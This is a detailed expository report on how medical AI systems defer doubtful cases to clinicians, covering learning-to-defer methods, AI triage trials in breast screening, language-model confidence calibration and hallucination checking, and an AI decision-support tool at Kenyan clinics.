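A doubtful output is worth sending to a clinician only if she is likely to do better than the software. Both may misread an unclear X-ray, for example. Learning to defer accounts for this by training on past cases that include both the clinician's answer and the software's. The system learns which cases clinicians handle better and defers those. It may defer a case on which the software is fairly confident, if clinicians are even more reliable there, or keep a doubtful one that clinicians tend to get wrong.

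Early learning-to-defer systems passed many cases to human experts. In one task, *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022) tested software that looked for additional illnesses in patients' records. Without deferral, the software's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.70. Two learning-to-defer methods raised it to 0.82, but they had to pass 49% and 54% of patients to human experts. Deferring by uncertainty alone helped only slightly.

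The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), explains how it works. CoDoC uses only the confidence score from an existing diagnostic tool, not the image itself, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without modifying that product.

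To train CoDoC, developers supply past cases with the tool's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the clinician is right when the tool is wrong, and how often the tool is right when the clinician is wrong. A preset weight determines how much a missed disease counts compared with a false alarm. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. Because few screened people have the disease, one unusual case could shift the cut-offs for deferral a lot, so the system smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

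Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In one version, CoDoC deferred to the usual two readers with arbitration. Compared with double reading alone, this version reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7, with about the same sensitivity (68.3% against 67.6%). The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the paper, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a fall of about 20%.

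The researchers took the readers' decisions from old records, so no radiologist used CoDoC in this test. Google DeepMind (2023) described the research as set in a "hypothetical medical setting". Radiologists who knew they were seeing only cases that were difficult for the software might read more carefully, recall more women, or tire sooner.

In the same paper, deferral did not help with every tool. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial tools that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them but did not improve the two most accurate tools, which were markedly better than the radiologists. To test whether a more flexible rule might have worked, the researchers let the system train on the test cases themselves and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with that unfair advantage, the system could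 gain very little. The radiologists may still have been right in some cases where the tools were wrong, but the confidence scores could not identify those cases. A hospital could run the same analysis on its own records before asking radiologists to review a tool's doubtful cases.

### After CoDoC

A Dutch team led by Verboom tested a simpler rule for mammography in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025). According to Healthcare in Europe, the software classified a mammogram as normal or recalled the woman only when its estimate was certain enough, and two radiologists read all the other mammograms. The rule separates the estimated chance of cancer from the uncertainty of that estimate. These are easy to confuse, but software can estimate a low chance of cancer with high uncertainty.

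The team applied the rule to 41,469 past mammograms, which included 332 cancers found at screening, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that cancer detection and recall were comparable to standard double reading, but radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the mammograms, so coverage was only 38%. Healthcare in Europe shows one cancer that radiologists had found and the software would have confidently missed. Verboom said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist ever seeing their mammogram. In RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, she said a prospective trial would be the ideal next step.

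Systems that read other kinds of scan also defer cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that estimates how badly a patient's liver is scarred and defers cases it considers unreliable to a radiologist. In the main test group, it deferred 36 of 192 patients. The radiologist's answer was correct, or closer to correct, in 23 of them, so about a third of the referrals brought no improvement. In two external test groups, the system deferred 26 of 99 patients and four of 50. The share of patients deferred ranged from 8% to 26% across the three groups, so a hospital that planned its staffing around another hospital's figure could badly misjudge how much radiologist time it needs.

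### How sure is a language model?

A mammography tool estimates the chance of cancer, and a doubt score can be based on that estimate. A language model produces text and assigns a probability to each word, but a low probability may only mean that the same fact could have been phrased differently. Developers have tried asking the model how confident it is, asking it the same question several times, and having a second model check the answer.

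Asking a model how confident it is works poorly as a way to choose which outputs a clinician should check. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested two small models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. On the easiest of three question sets, one model stated an average confidence of 83% when it was right and about 76% when it was wrong. The other stated 98% and 95%. These differences are too small for any confidence threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones well.

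Senoglu and colleagues then trained the models to make their stated confidence more accurate. They presented each question in four versions, combining the real image or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. They had each model answer every version ten times and trained its stated confidence to match the share of correct answers. The models described medical findings in the black images, which showed why such training might be needed.

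After training, the first model's average confidence on new questions from the same dataset was 72% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. With a threshold of 3 on a ten-point scale, the system flagged 10.6% of answers. More than nine in ten of the flagged answers were wrong, and they made up 49.8% of all errors. Without the training, the system flagged only 0.1% of answers at the same threshold and caught almost no errors.

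This is a large improvement, but half of the errors still went unflagged. The trained model answered 80.5% of these questions correctly, so about 11% of the unflagged answers were wrong. On a less familiar set of questions, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.64. On the hardest set, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, the AUROC was 0.51. Training had made the model less confident about hard questions in general, so it made far fewer wrong recommendations, but its confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Both models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and multiple-choice questions are simpler than clinical notes, so the figures could be higher or lower for a leading model working with clinical notes.

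Asking a model the same question several times is meant to expose unreliable answers, which should vary from one attempt to the next. This takes several times as much computing, and it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Senoglu and colleagues tested one such method, SteerConf, which varies the instructions about how cautious to be, then combines the answers and stated confidences. At the same threshold, it flagged 4.6% of answers and caught 9.9% of errors. Yet SteerConf was better calibrated than the newly trained model on this set, with an expected calibration error of 0.05 compared with 0.18. Most of its confidence scores lay close to the model's overall accuracy, which keeps calibration error low but makes wrong answers hard to pick out.

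### Can a second model find the errors?

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used a second model to check answers claim by claim. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines without access to their text. Software split the answers into single claims, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the guidelines and flagged contradictions. The researchers ran the procedure three times with four ways of searching the guidelines, then audited all 606 flags by hand. A clinician confirmed the real errors.

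Only 284 of the flags (47%) marked real errors, or "hallucinations". Another 235 marked claims that agreed with the guidelines, and the rest mostly involved other sources or different versions of the guidelines. For a clinician reviewing the flags, this accuracy is good, and far better than the one correct flag in ten in the earlier screening example. It is less good when software acts on the flags by itself. In this study, the system rewrote flagged claims automatically, and the rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the researchers identified in the final answers.

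The researchers then had GPT-5.4 judge the flagged claims again. It confirmed 234 of the 284 hallucinations (82.4%) and upheld 113 of the 235 mistaken flags. Because GPT-5.4 reviewed only claims that another model had already flagged, the 82.4% doesn't measure how many errors a second model would find by itself. If a hospital kept only the flags that both models supported, 61% of them would be real errors instead of 47%, but it would discard correct flags on 50 real errors. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so its review was a second opinion only on the flags, not on the claims themselves.

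To estimate how many errors the first checker had missed, the clinician reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the claims, 3.2% were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). At that rate, about 452 of the 14,274 claims the checker had accepted would be wrong. Adding the 284 flagged errors suggests that the checker found roughly 39% of all errors, with a range of 23% to 75% based on the confidence interval.

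It also changes the meaning of the paper's most reassuring result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only claims that the checker still flagged at the end. The 452 accepted errors in 1,920 answers would mean about one undetected error for every four answers. The errors that the clinician found were small deviations, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and none was an invented clinical fact.

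Disagreement between the models helped identify errors. When GPT-5.4 reviewed 300 claims that the other model had accepted, it disputed 11, and the clinician found three of those wrong. Among 89 randomly chosen claims that it had not disputed, two were wrong. Masimov and colleagues suggest concentrating human review on disputed claims, which would use a clinician's time efficiently. But if the 89 are typical of the undisputed claims, the 11 disputed claims included only about a third of the errors in the 300, and both models had accepted the rest.

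Repeating the check also helped. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Part of this gain may be misleading, because each run appears to have started with a new answer, and a run could not catch an error that its answer did not contain. The percentages also leave out errors that no run flagged.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar patients

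Lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch confident errors. In the table at the start, clinicians who check 600 of the 1,000 outputs still don't see two of the errors. Finding those two requires new information or a second model that tends to make different mistakes.

Flags can also become unreliable when the mix of patients changes. Humpherys and Jones give a hypothetical example of software that sorts breast images into "probably benign" and a low-suspicion category. Its developers trained it at a site where nine in ten such images were probably benign, and it gives one image a 70% probability of being "probably benign". At a clinic where only six in ten are probably benign, the correct probability for an identical image is 28%, so the other category is more likely. The software would still report 70%, so a threshold that worked at the first site would flag the wrong cases at the second.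 The guarantee of conformal prediction also fails when the mix of patients changes in this way.

Local data can partly fix this. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their mammography tool from British to American patients, its accuracy clearly fell. They then retrained only CoDoC's deferral rule on cases from the new site. The combined system did better than either the tool or the radiologists alone, and it needed 55% fewer human readings than having radiologists read every case. They report an improvement even after retraining on only 40 local cases. A hospital should be wary of relying on so few cases, because a small sample may contain hardly any of the rare, confident errors that matter most.

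The share of outputs a tool flags is easy to track, and a sudden change in it is a warning sign. If a tool usually flags 20% of cases and starts to flag 35%, the patients or the equipment may have changed. A steady rate doesn't rule out a problem, because an overconfident tool doesn't flag its new mistakes.

### Who gets deferred?

A single threshold can affect patient groups very differently. In the English data, the mammography tool raised more false alarms than the radiologists among women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women to a radiologist, even though it did not have their ages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the combined system did not outperform the radiologist for these women.

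Deferring more patients from one group is sensible if the software is worse for that group, but those patients may wait longer and benefit less from the tool. It is more dangerous if the software is wrong more often for a group but just as confident, because that group then gets too few checks. This may not be visible in the overall error rate. In the example with 200 flags, 12 of the 800 unflagged outputs are wrong, or 1.5%. If 700 of those outputs belong to one group and contain seven errors, and 100 belong to another and contain five, the error rates are 1% and 5%. A hospital would have to calculate error rates separately for each group to notice the difference, and it may have too few cases from small groups to be sure.

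### When "not flagged" becomes "safe"

Flags also change how people treat unflagged outputs. There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians treat a missing flag as reassurance, as pharmacists might with a missing alert. The closest evidence comes from interviews in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, a study of tuberculosis screening in Manila. Staff said they became more confident in their own assessment when the software's result matched it, and examined the patient more thoroughly when it did not. That is reasonable if the software is usually right, but it gives no protection when both the staff and the software miss the disease.

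Clinicians would miss more errors if they paid less attention to unflagged outputs. In the earlier cost comparison, they checked the flagged outputs carefully and spent two minutes on each of the other 800. They caught 60% of the errors in the unflagged outputs and missed nine errors overall. If they caught only 20%, they would miss 14 overall, close to the 16 they would miss without opening the unflagged outputs at all, and would still spend 1,600 minutes on them. A hospital that expects this to happen should count unflagged outputs as unchecked when it decides whether the tool is safe, and audit a sample of them.

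## What happened when AI decided which cases got human attention?

The largest tests of selective flagging come from breast screening, where software has decided how many radiologists look at a mammogram. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a third radiologist or a consensus meeting settles any disagreement. The second reading is meant to catch cancers that one radiologist would miss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that the German programme detected about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, even with double reading.

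Double reading of mammograms suits this kind of test because a programme can remove one human reading and still have another. Readers also look for the same disease in every mammogram, and more than 99 in 100 show no cancer. Most importantly, researchers can eventually count errors that nobody noticed, because a woman whose cancer was missed may be diagnosed before her next screening appointment (an interval cancer). Few other areas of medicine have such a clear record of what their checks missed.

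### How much reading did each design remove?

Five recent studies differ in how many human readings they removed, from none to most. *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* (Allegretto) describes a study at Johns Hopkins in the United States, where one radiologist reads each mammogram and the software only assists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram, but the software tagged the least suspicious ones "normal".

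In Scotland, the GEMINI study simulated replacing the second radiologist whenever the software agreed with the first that a woman did not need recalling (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). Sweden's MASAI trial sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of two (final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). Spain's AITIC trial went furthest by treating low-risk mammograms as normal with no human reading (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026).

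| Study | Who reads a mammogram that the AI considers low-risk | Human readings removed | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | One radiologist, as before | None | 7.0 and 6.7 | 12.8% and 12.3% |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, as before | None | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| GEMINI (partly simulated) | One radiologist, if she agrees | 19% to 31% | 10.7 and 9.7 | About 4.5% in both |
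| MASAI | One radiologist | 44% | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.2% and 2.0% (interim analysis) |
| AITIC | Nobody | 64% | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the programmes screen different women at different intervals. But the Johns Hopkins, MASAI and AITIC studies all used versions of the same product, Transpara 1.7, so software quality can't be the main reason their results differ.

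The additional cancers must come from the software's marks and alerts on mammograms that radiologists did read, because removing a reading can't find a cancer. PRAIM found more cancers without removing any readings. A higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that it was safe to have some mammograms read only once or not at all. Whether it was safe depends on which cancers the missing readings would have found.

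### One radiologist instead of two

In MASAI, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others, according to Sossavi and colleagues. The software showed its marks on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

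The trial randomly divided 105,934 women between this system and ordinary double reading. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial* reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without. If each reading took 41 seconds, the average Hovda and colleagues used for Norway, the system saved about 550 hours of reading.

The evidence on detection grew stronger as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the interim difference, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, was not statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0. But the trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

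MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers set the acceptable limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The estimated ratio was 0.88, meaning 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the whole confidence interval lies below 1.20, the AI system met the criterion for non-inferiority.

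The same confidence interval runs from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. Even so, ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

Interval cancers fell slightly in the MASAI trial, so its best estimate is that the system doesn't increase them, but a programme that adopts the system on this evidence accepts a small chance that it does. An 18% rise would be about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Saving readings at MASAI's rate would free roughly 1,000 hours of radiologists' time for the same number of women, or about 33 hours for each additional cancer, and few people would accept that trade.

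In MASAI, sensitivity was also higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This measure of sensitivity includes only diagnosed cancers, whether found at screening or between screenings. Together, these came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal, so without AI, most of the additional 1.2 would have been diagnosed after the trial's follow-up or never. If many of them would never have caused harm, part of the gain in sensitivity is overdiagnosis. The expert panel thinks this unlikely because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

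Single reading may have worked because few cancers reached a single reader. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an analysis of past mammograms, Transpara 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would read all of these mammograms. Transpara gave the top score to only 45% of mammograms that preceded an interval cancer, so one radiologist would read the other 55%.

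*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed mammograms from 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. Radiologists who looked again saw no sign of cancer in 69%, so a second radiologist would probably not have found most of these cancers at screening either. Automated checks are also limited by what the image shows.

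A radiologist still looked at every woman's mammogram in MASAI. Gommers told AJMC that the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI". Its results support removing the second check from most mammograms when AI chooses which ones still get it, but they can't show what would happen if the first check were removed too.

GEMINI supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker because the software only ran in the background while all 10,889 women had ordinary double reading. If the software had replaced the second radiologist whenever it and the first radiologist agreed not to recall a woman, human readings would have fallen by 37% without missing any cancer that double reading found. Letting the software also confirm the first radiologist's decisions to recall would have cut them by 44% but missed one cancer.

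Those simulations assume that the first radiologist would read the same way if she knew no colleague would read the mammogram after her. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test this, and they do not yet have the data on interval cancers. The software also rejected about one mammogram in ten as outside its approved use. Those mammograms would still need two radiologists, so the saving across a whole programme would be smaller than the headline figure.

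### No radiologist at all

AITIC used a paired design to compare two strategies for reading mammograms from the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced workload by 63.6% and increased cancer detection by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

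Recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), which failed the test of non-inferiority. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall was non-inferior, but according to the trial's abstract, it was not. About 220 more women were recalled for about 31 more cancers, or about seven additional recalls per additional cancer. That is about the usual yield for this programme, so the additional recalls were not wasteful by the programme's own standard.

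If the workload figure counts readings, the AI strategy saved about 40,000 of them, or 450 hours at 41 seconds each. On the Norwegian assumption that each recall takes a radiologist an hour, the additional recalls would use up almost half of that time. The real saving was probably larger, because some of the women had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays and takes longer to read.

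In the paired design, each woman serves as her own comparison, so chance differences between groups can't distort the result. Because radiologists also read the low-risk mammograms, the researchers can see which cancers the AI strategy would have missed. The rise from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 is a net figure, so it can include missed cancers if the strategy found a larger number of extra ones.

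A paired trial can't measure what would happen to women under the AI strategy alone. Women in such a trial are normally recalled if either strategy flags their mammogram, so a cancer that only the two unassisted radiologists spotted gets treated. Nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have surfaced as an interval cancer or been found at the next screen. Cancers that both strategies missed will surface eventually, but they count equally against both. Unlike MASAI, AITIC therefore can't produce two interval cancer rates to compare. Getting those rates for AITIC's strategies would take a trial that randomly assigns some women to have no radiologist look at a low-risk mammogram.

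PRAIM modelled a similar policy with German data by recalculating its results as if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the software tagged "normal". Detection was still 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, almost the same as the 17.6% with every mammogram read, and recalls fell by 15.0%. Most of the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled were also recalculations from old records, and on average they found 11% fewer recalls.

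The simulations predicted fewer recalls, but the trial that applied the policy to new mammograms found more. The products and programmes differ, but a more general reason to doubt the simulations is that they delete the recalls radiologists made among low-risk mammograms and assume that nothing else changes. In AITIC, radiologists read the remaining mammograms with the software's help and may have become more willing to recall patients. Recalls and detection both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

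### What did radiologists find among the "normal" mammograms?

In PRAIM, radiologists still read the mammograms that AI had tagged "normal". There were 154,891 of these in the group read with AI. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 of those recalled had cancer.

Radiologists read tagged mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. The averages were longer, at 39 seconds for tagged mammograms and 67 for all others. Assuming those averages, two readings per woman and an hour per recall, radiologists spent roughly 260 hours for each cancer they found among the tagged mammograms and about eight hours for each cancer they found among the others. Under the break-even rule, a programme should stop reading the tagged mammograms only if it values 260 hours of radiologists' time more than finding one more cancer at screening.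 A country with too few radiologists might make that choice if they could use those hours to find more cancers elsewhere.

The count of 20 cancers is a minimum because it excludes any that the radiologists also missed. The tag may have caused some of those misses. The software also classified mammograms in the comparison group, where radiologists used an ordinary viewer and did not see the result. These radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that would have been tagged, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 when radiologists used the viewer with AI. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias, but the same bias would also reduce useful recalls.

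This comparison is only suggestive, because the numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the gap. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use for each mammogram, and the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious images. A radiologist who saw something suspicious may have switched to the other viewer, which would move cancers into the comparison group.

Those choices are a problem for PRAIM as a whole. The software's tags were visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms with AI and the harder ones without. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis with one that adjusted for who read each mammogram and how the software had classified it. The adjusted result held up in several further checks, but a randomised trial would not have needed those checks. The paper lists Vara, the company that makes the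 software, among its authors' affiliations.

At Johns Hopkins, the software rated 61.3% of mammograms as low-risk. Radiologists recalled 8.5% of the women in this group, about 1,280. Eight of those recalled had cancer, which was invasive in six. If nobody had read the low-risk mammograms, recalls would have fallen by about 40%, but the programme would have missed eight of its 171 cancers.

### Sending radiologists back for a second look

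Software can also direct attention back to a mammogram that a radiologist has already read as normal, as PRAIM's "safety net" did. The radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing any marks. If she judged it normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion.

The alert appeared on 2,233 of 260,739 mammograms (0.9%). Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 11 alerts. Radiologists found only 20 cancers in the 154,891 mammograms marked "normal", so taking a second look at mammograms with alerts was a far better use of time, even though they took a median of 99 seconds to read.

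Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also cancers. More than a quarter of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of the benefit may be overdiagnosis. The result still contrasts with the heart-sound experiment, in which answering first did not clearly help physicians resist wrong advice. PRAIM's radiologists also answered first, but they were reconsidering one outlined spot that they could check at once.

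GEMINI set its alerts to go off more easily, and they sent 1,345 mammograms, or 12.4%, to a panel of senior readers after double reading had cleared them. The panel recalled 55 women, and 11 had cancer, so it reviewed 122 mammograms for each cancer found. In more than half of the cases the panel dismissed, an earlier mammogram showed that the spot had not changed, a comparison the software couldn't make.

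The panel spent less than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews, but each review involved two or three senior readers. GEMINI's reduction in human readings therefore depends on the size of the panel, falling from 31% if one person reviews each alert to 19% if three do. A stricter threshold would have sent back 896 mammograms for review and still found ten of the 11 cancers, so the other 449 reviews found one cancer.

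### When there is only one reader

American programmes normally use one radiologist per mammogram, so software has no second reading to replace. The Johns Hopkins team compared 24,520 women screened after the software was introduced with 21,630 screened in the two years before, and found no significant change in cancer detection or recall rates.

This is weak evidence that the software doesn't help. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in detection from roughly 17% lower to 30% higher, which includes the gains of 15% to 18% in AITIC and PRAIM. Patients and staff may also have changed between the two periods. The study shows that a hospital can buy the product without reducing its reading workload and see no measurable benefit after two years.

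The type of image might explain some of the difference. All the Johns Hopkins mammograms were tomosynthesis, and AITIC found no gain in detection with tomosynthesis either. But *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports higher detection with AI in a retrospective study of more than 100,000 tomosynthesis examinations.

AI could also add a second check where none exists. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes an American workflow with an AI-driven "Safeguard Review", which, unlike the European designs, adds work to improve accuracy. Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi wrote in an editorial that it raised general radiologists to the level of breast specialists, but they questioned how efficient the additional review was.

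### Interrupting clinicians only when something looks wrong

Outside imaging, the best-studied example is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its clinics in and around Nairobi. It reverses the usual roles. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, do the whole consultation, and a language model checks their notes in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three kinds of response:

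- Green means the model has no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means a possible safety problem, and a pop-up blocks the record until the clinician acknowledges it.

An earlier version required clinicians to ask for advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

Penda needed many revisions to get the interruptions right. In the first design, the model checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. Penda also had to decide what deserved a red alert. Missing vital signs did, but alerts for gaps in the patient's history went off so often that Penda relaxed the standard,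 even though the alerts were reasonable. Penda chose GPT-4o because a slower model would have answered too late.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. By their figures, there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of visits without the tool contained one. The share of visits that started with a red response fell from 45% to 35% over the study, so clinicians may have learned to avoid the mistakes. Even 35% is a lot for a system meant to interrupt only when needed.

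The result has two weaknesses. Several authors work for OpenAI, which makes the model, or for Penda. The physicians judged the written record, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes could appear to make fewer errors without treating anyone differently. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

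*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without a nearly identical tool. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

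The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool and 9% of those treated without it. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result establishes a benefit or a harm. As in the earlier study, reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the interruptions did not noticeably slow clinicians down.

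Clinicians at Penda often failed to act on good alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Since so few alerts were bad, in most of those decisions clinicians must have failed to follow good advice fully. Clinicians accepted too much advice in the experiments with planted errors, but at Penda, where a pop-up made them look at the alerts, they relied on the advice too little.

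Individual alerts can still matter a great deal. Njeri, a clinician who used the tool, told Michigan Public (2026) that she had referred a child to a specialist after the tool double-checked her work. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Such catches may be too rare to change an average across thousands of patients, most of whom recover whatever the clinician does. The panel's review can't show cases where the tool stayed green despite a serious mistake.

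### What does not carry over from screening

MASAI could remove one check on most mammograms and still leave another, because each would normally have had two. A primary care clinic has one clinician per patient, so if software there decides that a case needs no human attention, nobody sees it. AITIC, not MASAI, tested that arrangement, which also raises questions about approval and monitoring that a second-reader system can mostly avoid.

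Most screening mammograms are normal. Only about six in 1,000 women screened have cancer, so software can set aside more than half of the mammograms and miss very few cancers. At Penda, the model flagged problems in the first version of the record in more than a third of visits. When problems are that common, there is no large group of cases that can safely be left alone, so selective flagging saves much less work.

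Mammography software analyses the same image that the radiologist reads, whereas AI Consult receives only what the clinician has typed. If she doesn't notice a child's laboured breathing, the note won't mention it, and the model may not flag a problem. Selective flagging based on notes therefore depends on the observations of the clinician it is meant to check.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's software ran at 12 British sites, the mammograms differed enough from earlier ones that the thresholds needed resetting. Clinical notes vary far more between hospitals than mammograms do.

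Radiologists read screening mammograms in batches after the women have gone home, so a programme can send an image to another reader without disturbing anyone. In a consultation, advice that arrives a few minutes late may be useless, as Penda found. Time also matters for the patient. Most women at screening are well, and a missed cancer may still be treatable when it is found later, whereas missed sepsis can kill within days.

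Finally, screening programmes can use interval cancers to count their misses, but primary care has no equivalent. Agweyu and colleagues had to combine several kinds of treatment failure into one outcome, and it was still too rare to settle the question. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions. MASAI was about that size, but a clinic network that changes its software every few months may not be able to keep the same tool in place long enough to enrol that many patients.

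## How can AI that acts without a case-by-case check be supervised?

Some studies suggest that a clinician's review can make an AI's work worse. GPT-4 alone scored higher on written cases than physicians who used it, and physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses made more of them worse than better. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, such results contradict a basic principle of medical informatics, that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. If a reviewer rejects enough correct outputs, removing the review would improve care and save time.

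The main reply, from the same article, is that these studies isolate reasoning, much as a licensing exam does, and don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Many participants had also never used an advanced language model, so they might have worked better with one after practice. A written case also supplies facts that somebody in a clinic has to notice or ask about.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) makes a similar argument about prescription renewals. Whether a drug is still suitable may depend on new symptoms, blood tests, other illnesses and side effects, and a doctor reviewing a renewal request can discover that the patient is getting worse. The ACP therefore objects to AI approving renewals without a physician's review at the time.

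A review adds missing information only if the reviewer collects it, and a physician who reads the AI's summary at her desk hasn't examined the patient either. The information missing from test cases is therefore a good reason to keep AI away from tasks that depend on noticing things, but a weaker reason to have someone sign off on every output. These omissions matter least when the software receives nearly everything the decision depends on, as with a photograph of the retina.

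### Eye screening and normal chest X-rays

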